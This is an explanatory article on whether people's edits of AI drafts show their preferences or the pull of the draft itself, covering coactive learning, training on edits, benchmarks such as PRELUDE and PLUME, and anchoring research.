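# Do people's corrections of an AI system's answer show what they want, or where the system started?

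## What is a correction, and why might it stay close to the system's answer?

A correction is the changed version of an AI system's output that a person returns after seeing it. People make corrections as they work, by trimming a drafted email, moving an item up a list, changing a score or pushing a robot's arm off its path. Developers store many of these corrections and use them to train a system or fit it to a single user, assuming that corrections show what the person wants. But corrections tend to stay close to the system's original answer, and psychologists have argued since the 1970s that a starting value can pull a person's answer towards it. A small correction may therefore reflect the person's wishes, the starting point, or both.

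Suppose Tom asks a writing assistant to draft a message telling a colleague that a report will be late. He edits the draft before sending it. The log then holds his request, the assistant's draft, and the message he sent.

| Part of the record | Text |
|---|---|
| Request | Tell Priya the report won't be ready until Thursday. |
| Proposed answer | Dear Priya, I am writing to let you know that the report will be delayed until Thursday. I apologise for any inconvenience. |
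| Correction | Hi Priya, the report will be delayed until Thursday. I apologise for any inconvenience. |

Tom replaced one word and deleted eight, so the edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another, is nine words. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of record, which consists of a context, a response and the user's edited response. If Tom had sent the draft unchanged, the log would still contain a correction, with an edit distance of zero.

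The log lacks a fourth text, the message Tom would have written if he had never seen a draft. Without this independent answer, nobody can tell why Tom left in the stiff apology at the end.

### Where corrections arise and why developers want them

Doctors now edit many machine-written drafts. An "ambient scribe" records a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor revises and signs. Programmers similarly revise suggested code. In March 2026 GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, announced that from April 24 it would train its models on data from individual users of its Copilot assistant unless they opted out. This data would include the outputs they had "accepted or modified".

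Corrections to rankings are often less deliberate. In *Coactive Learning*, Shivaswamy and Joachims (2015) describe a search engine that shows results in the order A, B, C, D to a user who clicks on B and D. They infer from the clicks that the user would have preferred B, D, A, C. The user never wrote that list, and A stays above C only because the user clicked on neither. The two rankings are therefore close partly because of the rule used to build the corrected one. Shivaswamy and Joachims treat renting a different film from the one recommended, and repairing a machine translation, as the same type of feedback.

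Corrections to ratings and labels leave simpler records, with one number or category before the correction and another after. For a robot, the proposed answer is a planned movement. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), a person pushes a moving robot arm, and the robot uses the push as evidence of the person's objective. After a push that brings the arm closer to one table, the robot will also pass closer to a second table that nobody has mentioned.

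Developers want users' corrections mainly because people make them anyway. Developers usually teach a language model what people prefer by hiring annotators to choose the better of two responses. That costs money, and the labels usually need a quality check. Misra and colleagues argue that users' edits are free and of reasonable quality, because a user who edits an email needs the email. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, add that users may be unaware of some of their preferences or fail to put them into a prompt, but can easily fix a draft that looks wrong.

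Training on these data also seems to improve systems. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) describes a robot model that learned to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes from its own trials, reward feedback and human interventions. The training more than doubled its throughput on some of the harder tasks and roughly halved its failures, though these gains came from all the data combined, not the interventions alone. GitHub reported that interaction data from Microsoft employees had raised acceptance rates for Copilot's suggestions. But acceptance rates rise whenever people leave more suggestions in place, for whatever reason, so a higher rate may not mean the suggestions were better.

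Corrections can also add new information or fix errors, as well as express preferences. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) analysed 30,000 patient encounters for which a commercial AI scribe had drafted notes. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's input did not support. For example, a doctor may know of a recent test result or remember an unrecorded conversation. Other edits fixed errors, and some were matters of taste, such as using bullet points instead of prose. When Jeong and colleagues trained models on unfiltered edits, using partly synthetic data, the models wrote more unsupported statements because they had learned to add the kind of detail doctors add without having the doctors' knowledge.

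### Terms from the psychology of judgement

Anchoring occurs when a person's judgement shifts towards a value they have just considered. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) described it as insufficient adjustment, in which people start from an initial value, adjust it using what they know, and stop too soon. Different starting points therefore lead to different answers to the same question.

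Status-quo bias is the tendency to favour an option because it is already in place. *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) defines the status quo as doing nothing or keeping one's current or previous decision. A proposed answer becomes the status quo as soon as it appears on the screen, because a person who does nothing keeps it.

Coherent arbitrariness is a pattern in which an arbitrary starting value sets the overall level of someone's valuations, while the differences between those valuations remain sensible. The term comes from *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003). For example, a person might rank ten essays in a reasonable order but score them all twenty points higher because the first example they saw was scored generously.

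A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering a question. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews the case that how a question is asked often helps form the preference. On the older view, familiar from economics, people already have their preferences and the question only reveals them.

These ideas overlap. Status-quo bias is a pattern of choice with several possible causes, and Samuelson and Zeckhauser count anchoring among them, along with the cost of switching and a reluctance to abandon earlier commitments. Finding that people keep what a system proposes therefore doesn't show why they keep it.

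### Four explanations of a small correction

Tom's apology is a convenient test case. He left "I apologise for any inconvenience" exactly as the assistant wrote it.

Perhaps the proposed answer was already nearly right. Tom wanted a short, polite note with an apology in it, and he had to change only nine words to get it. A learning system should then take his correction at face value, including the parts he left alone. Gao and colleagues built a method that does this. It writes a description of what the user seems to like, such as "bullet points", and uses it to guide the next draft. If the user then makes only a very small edit, or none, the method saves the description as correct for that kind of task. That inference was safe in their experiments because GPT-4 played the user and left a draft alone only when it judged that the draft met a preference fixed in advance. Human users may have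 other reasons to leave a draft alone.

Effort is one such reason. Tom may find the apology stiff and want something warmer, but writing a better line takes a minute, and the email is only about a late report. He can reasonably leave it as it is, since, as Samuelson and Zeckhauser point out, keeping the status quo is rational whenever switching is more trouble than it is worth. Tom's changes are still good evidence of what he wants, but the parts he left alone are weak evidence, because they show only that any remaining flaws bothered him less than the work of fixing them. A system should therefore give less weight to unchanged passages, especially where changing them would have taken a lot of work. The developer can also make changes easier, for instance by offering two or three other closing lines that Tom can choose with a click.

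Effort affects corrections even when the answers are short. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels suggested by an AI system. Some only had to mark a label as wrong, while others also had to supply the right one. The group with the extra work made fewer corrections and left more errors in place, but its overall accuracy was slightly higher, 68% against 66%, because it also marked fewer correct labels as wrong.

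Even if editing took no effort, Tom might keep the apology because the draft has influenced his judgement. Without the draft he would have typed "sorry about that", but after reading a formal apology he thinks the occasion calls for one. Making editing easier would not help, because he sees nothing left to edit. The learning system would have to estimate how far the draft shifted his judgement, and guess that his preference lies further from the draft than his correction does. To do that, it needs some answers that Tom, or people like him, wrote without seeing a draft.

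The proposal may also have changed what Tom wanted. Suppose he had no view on whether a two-day delay deserves an apology, read a draft that included one, and now thinks it does, and would still think so the next day. Subtracting the draft's pull would then be a mistake, because it would give him a message he doesn't want. But his correction doesn't independently support the draft either, since he might have been just as content without an apology if the draft had left it out. If the developer trains on many such corrections, the training data will label the model's own habits as users' preferences. It would be more useful to act before the correction, for example by asking Tom about tone before he sees any text, or by varying the drafts to find out which of his wishes change with them.

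A pulled judgement and a changed preference are easy to confuse, because both leave Tom sincerely satisfied with a sentence he would not have written. Slovic opens with a story about baseball umpires that illustrates the difference. One umpire calls the pitches "as I see them", which implies that there is a fact about each pitch and that his report of it can be biased. If Tom is like him, he has a preference about apologies and the draft has distorted his reading of it. Another umpire says the pitches "ain't nothing till I call them". On that view, Tom had no preference about the apology until he dealt with the draft, so there is no earlier preference to recover.

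More than one explanation can apply to the same edit. Tom may keep the date because it is right, the apology because he is too busy to improve it, and the word "delayed" because he has come to like it. A learning system that applies a single rule to the whole message will then be wrong about part of it.

### A worked example

Differences in formality are hard to measure in text, so suppose a scale from 0 to 100 describes how formal a person's emails should be. The person prefers 50. The system proposes 90, and the person corrects it to 74.

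The proposed answer was 40 points from the preferred one. The person moved 16 points and left 24, which is 60% of the gap. In symbols:

correction = preferred value + γ × (proposal − preferred value)

74 = 50 + 0.6 × (90 − 50)

The proposal is the number the system displays, and the correction is the number the person returns. The preferred value is the number the person would choose if the proposal had no influence. The anchoring weight, γ (gamma), is the share of the gap between the proposal and the preferred value that remains after the correction. If the proposal is 90 and the preferred value is 50, the person would return 50 when γ is 0 and leave 90 unchanged when γ is 1.

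The same formula describes a weighted average. The person's own preference has a weight of 0.4 and the proposal 0.6, and 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 90 again makes 74. Researchers can estimate such weights when they have a person's answers from before and after a suggestion. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) did this for estimates in pathology. When the AI prediction was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate, the prediction had a weight of 0.74 in the final answer and the first estimate 0.26. When the prediction was further from the truth, its weight was 0.30 and the first estimate's was 0.64. The weight on the prediction is a measured counterpart of γ, and a high value is clearly not a fault when the prediction is the better number. In matters of taste, there is no outside truth to settle which number is better.

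The anchoring weight γ measures how much distance remains, whether or not anchoring is the cause. A person who stopped at 74 because the slider was awkward would also have a γ of 0.6. The formula also assumes that the person has a preferred value independent of the proposal. If seeing 90 made the person want 74, "preferred value" could mean what they wanted before or what they want now. Finally, the preference is known to be 50 only because the example stipulates it. An ordinary log would hold only 90 and 74, which are consistent with other preferences too.

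Misra and colleagues distinguish three ways a developer can use the correction to 74, and the system learns something different from each. Training the model to reproduce the correction would aim it at 74, which is 24 points too high. Treating the size of the change as a measure of dissatisfaction would give a shortfall of 16, when the true shortfall is 40. The developer can also treat the two answers as a comparison and conclude only that the person prefers 74 to 90, which is true. Misra and colleagues suggest this third use when people improve a response only part of the way.

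In robotics, *Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (2020) relies on even less, using only the direction of a correction and ignoring its size. In the example, the direction is "lower", which does not show how much lower, so the system needs further corrections from other starting points. *BEE* (2026) instead uses the consistency of people's corrections. It trains a model to predict how a human would correct a robot's proposed action, and keeps the robot close to the human only along the dimensions of movement where the corrections agree. This guards against erratic corrections but would not detect a steady pull toward the system's proposal. A person who returned 74 every time the system proposed 90 would look perfectly reliable while being 24 points from 50 each time.

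## What do systems that learn from corrections assume about small steps?

A steady pull towards the proposed answer does more or less harm depending on what a system's designers took a correction to mean. The least demanding assumption is that a correction improves on the proposed answer by some unknown amount. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, showed that a system can learn under this assumption alone, and later work on edited text builds on their model.

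### Better, but not best

In each round of coactive learning, the system receives a context, such as a search query, and shows the answer that scores highest under its current estimate of what the user values. The user returns a correction, and the system revises its estimate before the next round. Every answer has a utility, a number for how much the user values it, but the system has no access to this number. The correction must have a higher utility than the proposed answer, but it need not be the best one available.

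Other learning methods need more from users. Ordinary supervised learning needs the best answer as its label, and "bandit" methods need a numerical rating of the answer shown. Shivaswamy and Joachims argue that users often cannot supply either. Their model instead assumes a user who looks through some of the possible answers and picks roughly the best of those. The model allows all of those answers to be close to the one the system proposed, so the user's correction may be only a small step.

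If corrections could be arbitrarily tiny, though, the system might never get anywhere. Shivaswamy and Joachims therefore measure how informative a correction is. A correction is α-informative if

utility of correction − utility of proposal ≥ α × (utility of best answer − utility of proposal)

The number α (alpha), between 0 and 1, is the minimum share of the possible improvement that a correction must achieve. At α = 1 the user always returns the best answer, and at α = 0.1 each correction achieves at least a tenth of the possible improvement. The system does not need to know α, which is used only to prove how well the system will do. When a correction falls short of the required improvement, a slack term ξ (xi) records the shortfall. The theory can therefore handle any sequence of corrections, including ones that make the answer worse, but its guarantee weakens as the slack adds up.

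### The preference perceptron

The simplest algorithm of this kind is the preference perceptron. It describes each answer by a list of numbers called features, and assumes that the user's utility is a weighted sum of them. The weights start at zero. After each correction the algorithm makes one change:

new weights = old weights + features of the correction − features of the proposal

Suppose the features count the phrases in an email. When Tom changes "Dear" to "Hi", the weight on "Hi" rises by one and the weight on "Dear" falls by one. The apology he left in place appears in both texts, so its counts cancel and its weight doesn't change. The perceptron therefore learns nothing from an unchanged passage, whereas in the method of Gao and colleagues, a nearly unchanged draft counts as evidence that the system's guess about the user was right.

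Shivaswamy and Joachims measure success by regret, the utility of the best answer minus the utility of the one shown. After T rounds, the perceptron's average regret is at most

(sum of the slack terms) ÷ (αT) + 2R‖w\*‖ ÷ (α√T)

Here R is the largest possible length of a feature vector, and ‖w\*‖ is the length of the user's true weight vector. If every correction is α-informative, the slack is zero and only the second term remains. That term is proportional to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

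The proof relies on the system always showing the answer that its current weights rank highest. Those weights therefore never score the correction above the proposal, which limits their length to at most 2R√T after T rounds. Each correction's gain in true utility adds the same amount to the inner product of the learned weights and the user's true weights, w\*. That inner product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so the total gain from all T corrections is at most 2R√T‖w\*‖. If the proposals stayed bad, α-informative corrections would keep recovering a fixed share of a large gap, and their total gain would grow in proportion to T. It would eventually exceed the limit, so the proposals must get better. Shivaswamy and Joachims also prove that no algorithm can improve on the square-root rate in general, even if the user returns the best answer every time.

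### What a constant pull does to the guarantee

The formality example shows how anchoring changes α. Suppose the utility of an answer y is −(y − θ)², the negative of its squared distance from the preferred value θ (theta). If θ is 50, the proposal of 90 has a utility of −1,600 and the correction to 74 has a utility of −576. The correction gains 1,024 of a possible 1,600, or 64%.

In general, a correction leaves a share γ of the distance, and therefore a share γ² of the lost utility. It recovers the rest:

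α = 1 − γ²

The person moved only 40% of the way but recovered 64% of the utility, because the first few points moved add the most under this utility function. The advantage disappears when the pull is strong. At γ = 0.9, the person returns 86 and recovers only 19% of the utility.

| Anchoring weight γ | Correction of 90 | α | Main term of the bound | Corrections needed for the same guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
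| 0 | 50 | 1 | × 1 | × 1 |
| 0.6 | 74 | 0.64 | × 1.6 | × 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 86 | 0.19 | × 5.3 | × 28 |

The last column grows as 1/α², because the main term falls only with the square root of the number of rounds. These figures describe a worst-case guarantee, so a real system might do better.

A steady pull therefore slows coactive learning but doesn't lead it to the wrong answer. The preference perceptron can represent this utility function if its features are the formality score and the square of that score. If the scale is shrunk to run from 0 to 1 and the person's γ is 0.6, the first eight proposals, converted back to the original scale, are 90, 0, 9, 61, 36, 61, 38 and 59. They swing above and below 50 and slowly approach it, although the person never returns 50. The algorithm learns from the direction of each correction, which is always towards 50.

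This works only if people keep correcting as the proposals get closer. Suppose a person leaves alone any proposal between 40 and 60. Once the system proposes 60, the person doesn't change it, so the weights stop changing and the system can go on proposing 60 forever. The guarantee allows for this, because the slack term then equals α times the remaining regret, and dividing it by α gives back all of that regret. The error can therefore be permanent, whereas a pull that shrinks every correction by the same proportion only slows learning.

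The theory also assumes that the user's utility is fixed before the proposal appears. If the proposal changes what the user wants, the bound no longer describes distance from any one preference.

### Coactive learning with language models

A language model has too many possible outputs to describe with a short list of features. *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to any method that learns to rank pairs of answers. Its bound replaces 2R‖w\*‖√T with the total loss of the ranking method but still divides everything by α, so the 1/α penalty for anchoring remains.

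The CoRLL algorithm shows the user a draft, records the user's edited version as better than the draft, and updates the model by direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected one, and compares both probabilities with those of a fixed reference model to keep the writing from degenerating.

Tucker and colleagues tested CoRLL on summaries of Reddit posts and on helpful replies to requests. In both tasks the model learned from very weak corrections. For the summaries, the simulated user needed to rewrite only the last five tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. GPT-4, used as the judge, preferred the trained summariser to the untrained one 67% of the time, compared with 56% when the summariser was trained on choices between two of its own summaries. In a smaller experiment on film reviews, they varied α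 from 0.1 to 1. The model learned at every value, though more slowly at low ones, as the theory predicts. It also learned when about 40% of the "improved" texts were worse than the drafts.

The user in these experiments was another language model, trained in advance to be good at the task. In the main condition, it wrote several new responses without borrowing the draft's wording and returned the one that beat the draft by the smallest margin. A person anchored by the draft would keep much of its wording and might misjudge how good it is. The experiments therefore show that a model can learn from small improvements, but not that it can learn from people whom the draft has influenced.

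### Copying edits, comparing them and counting them

Misra and colleagues distinguish three uses of an edit, which differ in how much of the draft's pull they pass on. The most direct is to fine-tune the model on the edited texts. Misra and colleagues prove that part of the resulting error shrinks as the log of edits grows, but the rest does not. The lasting part depends on how far the original model was from the ideal one, and on the smallest chance that a user will turn a draft into the best response. If that chance is only 10% for some request, the edited texts may keep up to 90% of the drafts' distance from the ideal, and training on more edits of the same drafts will teach the model to reproduce that distance more accurately.

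In the formality example, even a million corrections would leave the model at 74. The developer can make further progress by deploying the new model and collecting corrections to its drafts. At γ = 0.6, repeating this moves the model from 90 to 74, then 64 and then 59. At γ = 0.9, three rounds move it only to 86, 82 and then 79.

Training on comparisons uses only the fact that the person prefers 74 to 90. Misra and colleagues' guarantee for DPO has no lasting error of the kind that affects copying. But it requires the log to cover a wide enough range of responses and users' edits to follow a particular pattern.

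The developer can also train the model to reduce the amount of editing. A pull of constant strength does little harm, since every edit shrinks by the same proportion and the preferred answer still needs the least editing. But if some kinds of draft exert a stronger pull than others, the system can learn to favour a worse draft. For example, a draft that is 40 points off, with γ at 0.9, attracts an edit of 4 points, while one that is only 15 points off, with γ at 0.6, attracts an edit of 6. Misra and colleagues define the ideal model as one that keeps expected editing low while staying reasonably close to the original model. Their theory therefore cannot detect this problem, because it counts a draft that discourages editing as a good one.

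Misra and colleagues tested copying against comparing in experiments with two simulated users, both played by a language model. The "strong" user edited each draft to meet all of its assigned preferences. The "weak" user picked only a few of them to meet each time. After training on one user's edits, each model wrote for the strong user. The table shows how much editing these drafts needed on average, as a share of the draft's length, so lower is better.

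| Training method | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Copying edits | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Comparisons (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

For summaries, copying worked well with the strong user's edits but barely helped with the weak user's. Comparisons were more reliable for emails, where the results were the same for both users, than for summaries. With the strong user's edits, they left the model worse at summaries than no training. The apparent advantage of comparisons for summaries with the weak user, 0.83 against 0.93, is small compared with the variation between the three runs. Combining copying and comparisons gave by far the best summaries. Misra and colleagues did not test the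 cost method, which they found hard to implement.

The weak user is a reasonable model of someone who fixes only part of a draft. But its preferences never changed, and it acted on a random selection of them. What a person leaves uncorrected may instead depend on the draft, with the most polished or familiar passages changed least often.

### The balance equation

The pattern that Misra and colleagues assume is called the balance equation. It compares how often users edit a response y into another response y′ with how often they edit y′ into y:

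chance of editing y into y′ ÷ chance of editing y′ into y = π\*(y′) ÷ π\*(y)

Here π\* is the probability that the ideal model gives to a response, so a higher value means a better response. Suppose users who see "Dear Priya" change it to "Hi Priya" 30% of the time, and users who see "Hi Priya" change it to "Dear Priya" 10% of the time. The equation implies that π\* is three times as high for "Hi" as for "Dear". A developer can use it to calculate how strong a preference is from how often users make each edit.

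Misra and colleagues give one example of a user who satisfies the equation. This user returns the best response with a certain extra probability and otherwise picks at random from all the responses. The user's choice does not depend on the draft, so the example does not cover anchoring.

The equation also holds for some users who stay close to the draft. One example is a user who only considers moving formality one point up or down, and considers both directions equally often. If a score of 59 is twice as good as 60, this user might accept the move from 60 to 59 two times in three and the reverse move one time in three. The ratio of edits is then two to one, as the equation requires. Because the steps are equally small in both directions, their size doesn't affect the ratio. However, Misra and colleagues also assume that users have some chance of reaching the best response from any draft.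 This user would break that assumption, and the guarantee for copying edits would then be empty.

A constant pull can satisfy the equation too. Suppose the person's answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. Without a proposal, they would centre on 50. After a proposal of 90, with γ at 0.6, they centre on 74. If the same rule applies to every proposal, the balance equation holds exactly and implies a preference centred on 50, but one that is too widely spread. Its standard deviation is 5 ÷ √(1 − γ²), which is about 6 points at γ = 0.6 and 11 at γ = 0.9. A system trained this way would learn the right level of formality but underestimate how much the person cares about it.

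The equation fails when people are more likely to leave some drafts alone than others. Let s(y) be the chance that a user sends draft y unchanged for reasons unrelated to its quality, such as being in a hurry. Every chance of editing y into something else then shrinks by a factor of 1 − s(y). Putting this into the balance equation shows that the system recovers

π\*(y) × 1 ÷ (1 − s(y))

up to a constant, instead of the true preference π\*(y). If s(y) is the same for every draft, the extra factor cancels and does no harm. But a draft that people leave alone 90% of the time has its weight multiplied by 10, while one that they leave alone half the time has its weight doubled. The system will treat the first as five times as good as the second when the two are equally good.

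Removing unchanged drafts from the training data does not help. A draft that users rarely edit rarely appears as the losing half of a pair but appears as the winning half as often as before, so it looks better than it is.

Edits that are easier in one direction cause a similar distortion. Suppose users are equally happy with or without a closing apology. They delete it 30% of the time when a draft includes it, because deleting takes a second, and they type one 5% of the time when a draft leaves it out. The balance equation then implies that a message without the apology is six times as good. With three such optional sentences, it implies that the shortest version is 216 times as good as the longest. A system trained on these comparisons would learn to write short messages for people who are equally happy with longer ones.

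### When the draft shapes the simulated user

Comparisons still work if the draft affects how far people move, but they can't help when people leave in something from the draft that they would never have written themselves. A widely used test for learning from edits has this problem. Gao and colleagues built the test, PRELUDE, to evaluate their own method, CIPHER. In PRELUDE, a system summarises articles or writes emails for a simulated user with hidden preferences, and the score is the amount of editing the user does. CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with a system that learned nothing.

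*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) examined the test and found that the draft could influence what the user wrote. In one example, the system wrongly guesses that the user likes a question-and-answer format and summarises an article about hot dogs as four questions with answers. The user wants a style suited to young children. It edits the draft so that a hot dog becomes "a yummy snack", but keeps all four questions. When the same user summarises the article without a draft, it writes two short paragraphs with no questions. A system that learned from the edited version could take the remaining questions as evidence that its guess was right.

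The evidence is one worked example in which the user was a language model. It shows that the test can reward a system for its own errors, but not how often people would keep the questions.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also criticise the scoring. Because PRELUDE's simulated user leaves acceptable drafts alone, a draft that meets 65% of the preferences can earn the same perfect score as one that meets all of them. Edit distance can also be smaller between texts in different styles than between texts in the same style. Two haiku about hot dogs, written from identical instructions, were 17 edits apart, but one of them was only 16 edits from a plain one-sentence summary.

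In their replacement test, PLUME, the user and the system do each task separately, and the system then compares its text with the user's. The system's draft can no longer influence the user, and the system learns something from every task, not just from the drafts that someone edited. But a person would have to write the whole text, while the main attraction of corrections is that people make them anyway.

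Edit distance is also much less useful when people write their own text instead of editing a draft. When Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues removed the editing step from PRELUDE, the correlation between edit distance and the accuracy of the inferred preferences weakened from −0.43 to −0.09. Two people can write the same email in the same style and choose different words throughout. Edit distance had looked informative partly because the edited text kept so much of the draft. PLUME instead uses a language model to score how well a text meets each preference, and this score correlated much more strongly with the quality of the inferred preferences, at 0.73.

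Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also introduced PROSE, a method for learning from separate texts. It infers the user's preferences, writes a new text based on them, compares that with the user's text and revises the inferred preferences. It then discards any preference that the user's other writing does not support. On a scale where 0 is a system given no information about the user and 100 is one given the true preferences, PROSE scored 33 points higher than CIPHER. Adding the system's draft to the user's text raised PROSE's score by only about 4 points, so most of what it learned was available from the user's own writing.

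### Pushing a robot

A person can make a small correction to a robot's movement by pushing its arm. Older controllers treated the push as a disturbance, and the arm returned to its planned path when the person let go. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues programmed a robot to learn from the push instead. The robot bends its planned path slightly in the direction of the push and compares the features of the two paths, such as the height of a cup above the table. It then shifts its weights towards the features of the bent path. This update is close to the preference perceptron's, and the paper notes the similarity to coactive learning.

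Their model of the person includes a penalty that rises with the square of the force applied. Someone who cares a lot about the height of the cup may still push gently, because pushing is tiring and the robot should do the rest. The model therefore doesn't treat a small correction as a sign of a weak preference. It does assume that the person knows what they want and that the robot's plan doesn't affect that preference.

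A push may also change something the person was happy with, which is a different problem from an edited email that still contains something the writer dislikes. For example, pushing a robot's seven-jointed arm sideways may also tilt the cup it is holding, and a robot that learns from every feature of the push will treat the tilt as part of the correction. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues reduced this problem by updating only the feature that best matched the push.

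Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, hold the robot's movement fixed and let the person rearrange the scene. Dragging a robot's arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table's edge and lengthens its path, so the robot can't tell which change mattered. If the person moves the laptop, only the laptop can explain the correction. In a simulated scene with a cup beside the laptop, none of the models tested could learn from corrections to the arm that the laptop was the object to avoid, but one learned it when the laptop was moved. Ngui and colleagues made all the corrections themselves and have not yet studied how other people would make them.

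In Ngui and colleagues' design, the person edits the scene until the robot's existing movement becomes acceptable. The stopping point shows the minimum the person will accept, which may be some way from the arrangement they would like best. Ngui and colleagues propose using these stopping points to estimate how strong a preference is relative to the effort of moving, but they have not yet tried it.

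## Why do judgements stay close to a starting value?

A starting value can pull people's answers toward it, even when it is random. In the best-known evidence for this, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune to produce a number between 0 and 100. They then asked people whether a percentage, such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations, was higher or lower than that number. Participants gave their own estimate by moving up or down from it. The median estimate for African countries was 25% in the group that started from 10 and 45% in the group that started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

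The starting values were 55 points apart and the answers were 20 points apart, or 36% of that difference. If both groups would have given the same median answer without the wheel, and the wheel influenced both groups equally strongly, the anchoring weight γ was 0.36 and the median without the wheel would have been about 34%. Calculating either figure requires answers from both groups.

A starting value can also come from a person's own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 and so on down to 1, and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upwards from there, so the descending order gave them a larger number to start from.

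In most later experiments, as in the wheel study, participants make a comparison and then an estimate. *Anchoring effect*, a book chapter with instructions for classroom demonstrations, recommends this method and states that 20 participants are enough to show the effect. Someone correcting a draft similarly has to decide whether it needs changing and how far to change it. Psychologists still disagree about why the first number affects the estimate, and their explanations predict different corrections.

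### Two reasons to stop early

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people adjust too little from a starting value, and Epley and Gilovich added a rule for when people stop adjusting. As Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010) describe it in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, people check whether their current estimate is good enough, move further from the starting value if it isn't, and check again. Most people find a wide range of values plausible, so they tend to stop at the edge of that range closest to the starting value.

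The person in the earlier example prefers a formality score of 50 but accepts anything from 40 to 60. They lower the score to 60 if the system proposes 90, and raise it to 40 if the system proposes 10. Their preference is the same in both cases, but the corrected scores differ by 20 points, the width of the acceptable range.

*Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues, 2018) tested a model in which stopping early is a sensible use of time. Each step of thought takes equally long but improves the estimate less than the one before. Suppose each step removes a fifth of the remaining gap between a person's estimate and the answer they would reach with unlimited time. If they start 40 points away, the first step removes 8 points and the tenth about 1. After five steps, roughly a third of the gap is left, and a person with other things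 to do may reasonably stop there. In the model, the number of steps depends on how much time and errors matter, so about the same share of the gap remains wherever the person starts.

| Proposed score | Correction if the person stops at the first acceptable score | Correction if a third of the gap remains |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 60 | 63 |
| 70 | 60 | 57 |
| 60 | 60 (unchanged) | 53 |
| 10 | 40 | 37 |

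When the proposal is 90, the two accounts are hard to tell apart, but they affect coactive learning differently. Learning only slows if people leave a constant share of the gap uncorrected, but it can get stuck at 60 if they stop at the first acceptable score.

*Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) reports that people also stop early because they avoid changes that feel too large. Tom might accept a much shorter email but still hesitate to delete most of a polite draft, because that seems drastic.

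It is less clear that people adjust this way from a value someone else supplies. Epley and Gilovich (2004) argued in *Are adjustments insufficient?* that people adjust from values they think of themselves and know to be wrong. For instance, someone estimating the freezing point of vodka may start from 0°C, knowing that vodka freezes at a lower temperature. Epley and Gilovich argued that people do not adjust this way from an uncertain value that comes from an outside source. If so, they would not adjust this way from most AI proposals.

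Simmons and colleagues concluded instead that people do adjust from supplied values, but that the adjustment is hard to detect when people don't know which direction to adjust. People who correct a draft often know the direction, because the draft strikes them as too long or too formal. Their corrections may therefore involve more adjustment than answers to quiz questions about rivers.

### Does less time mean a stronger pull?

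If people move away from a starting value step by step, hurrying them should leave them closer to it. Lieder and colleagues tested a version of this idea by penalising slow answers. Participants predicted when a man would catch a bus, using the timetable, the time he reached the stop and ten past departures. Before each prediction, they said whether he would leave before or after a time the experimenters had chosen. Depending on the round, they lost points for every second they took, for inaccurate predictions, for both or for neither.

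People moved 44% of the way from their estimated starting point to the true departure time when they lost points only for errors, and 25% when they lost points only for taking time. This supports the idea that people decide how much thought an answer is worth. A doctor revising a clinical note might therefore correct more of it when a mistake would be serious, and less when the waiting room is full.

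However, these percentages are poor estimates of how strongly the starting value pulled on predictions. Bus delays were partly random, so even a perfect forecaster could not have closed the whole gap. In the paper's example, the experimenters supplied times 20 minutes apart, but average predictions differed by only 2 minutes. The weight on the supplied time was therefore about 0.1, far less than the 56% to 75% of the gap that remained.

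In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) tested the prediction more directly by limiting the time people had. They ran four studies with 898 people in total and registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance.

In the first study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a hint that was either twice or half the true length. Some had two minutes for the whole task and others had as long as they liked. Estimates were on average 1,567 km longer after high hints than after low ones, although the rivers were equally long. The difference was 1,629 km for people under time pressure and 1,507 km for the rest, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In another study, 368 people answered classic questions, such as the top speed of a house cat, and again showed strong anchoring that did not depend on the time limit.

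The other two studies changed the way people gave their answers. When 290 people estimated the distance between two cities by clicking on a line marked with the starting value, the effect reversed, and raising the starting value by 100 km lowered their estimates by about 56 km. When 60 people chose between two possible answers, neither the starting value nor the time limit had a detectable effect. Across all four studies, the correlation between time pressure and the strength of anchoring was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

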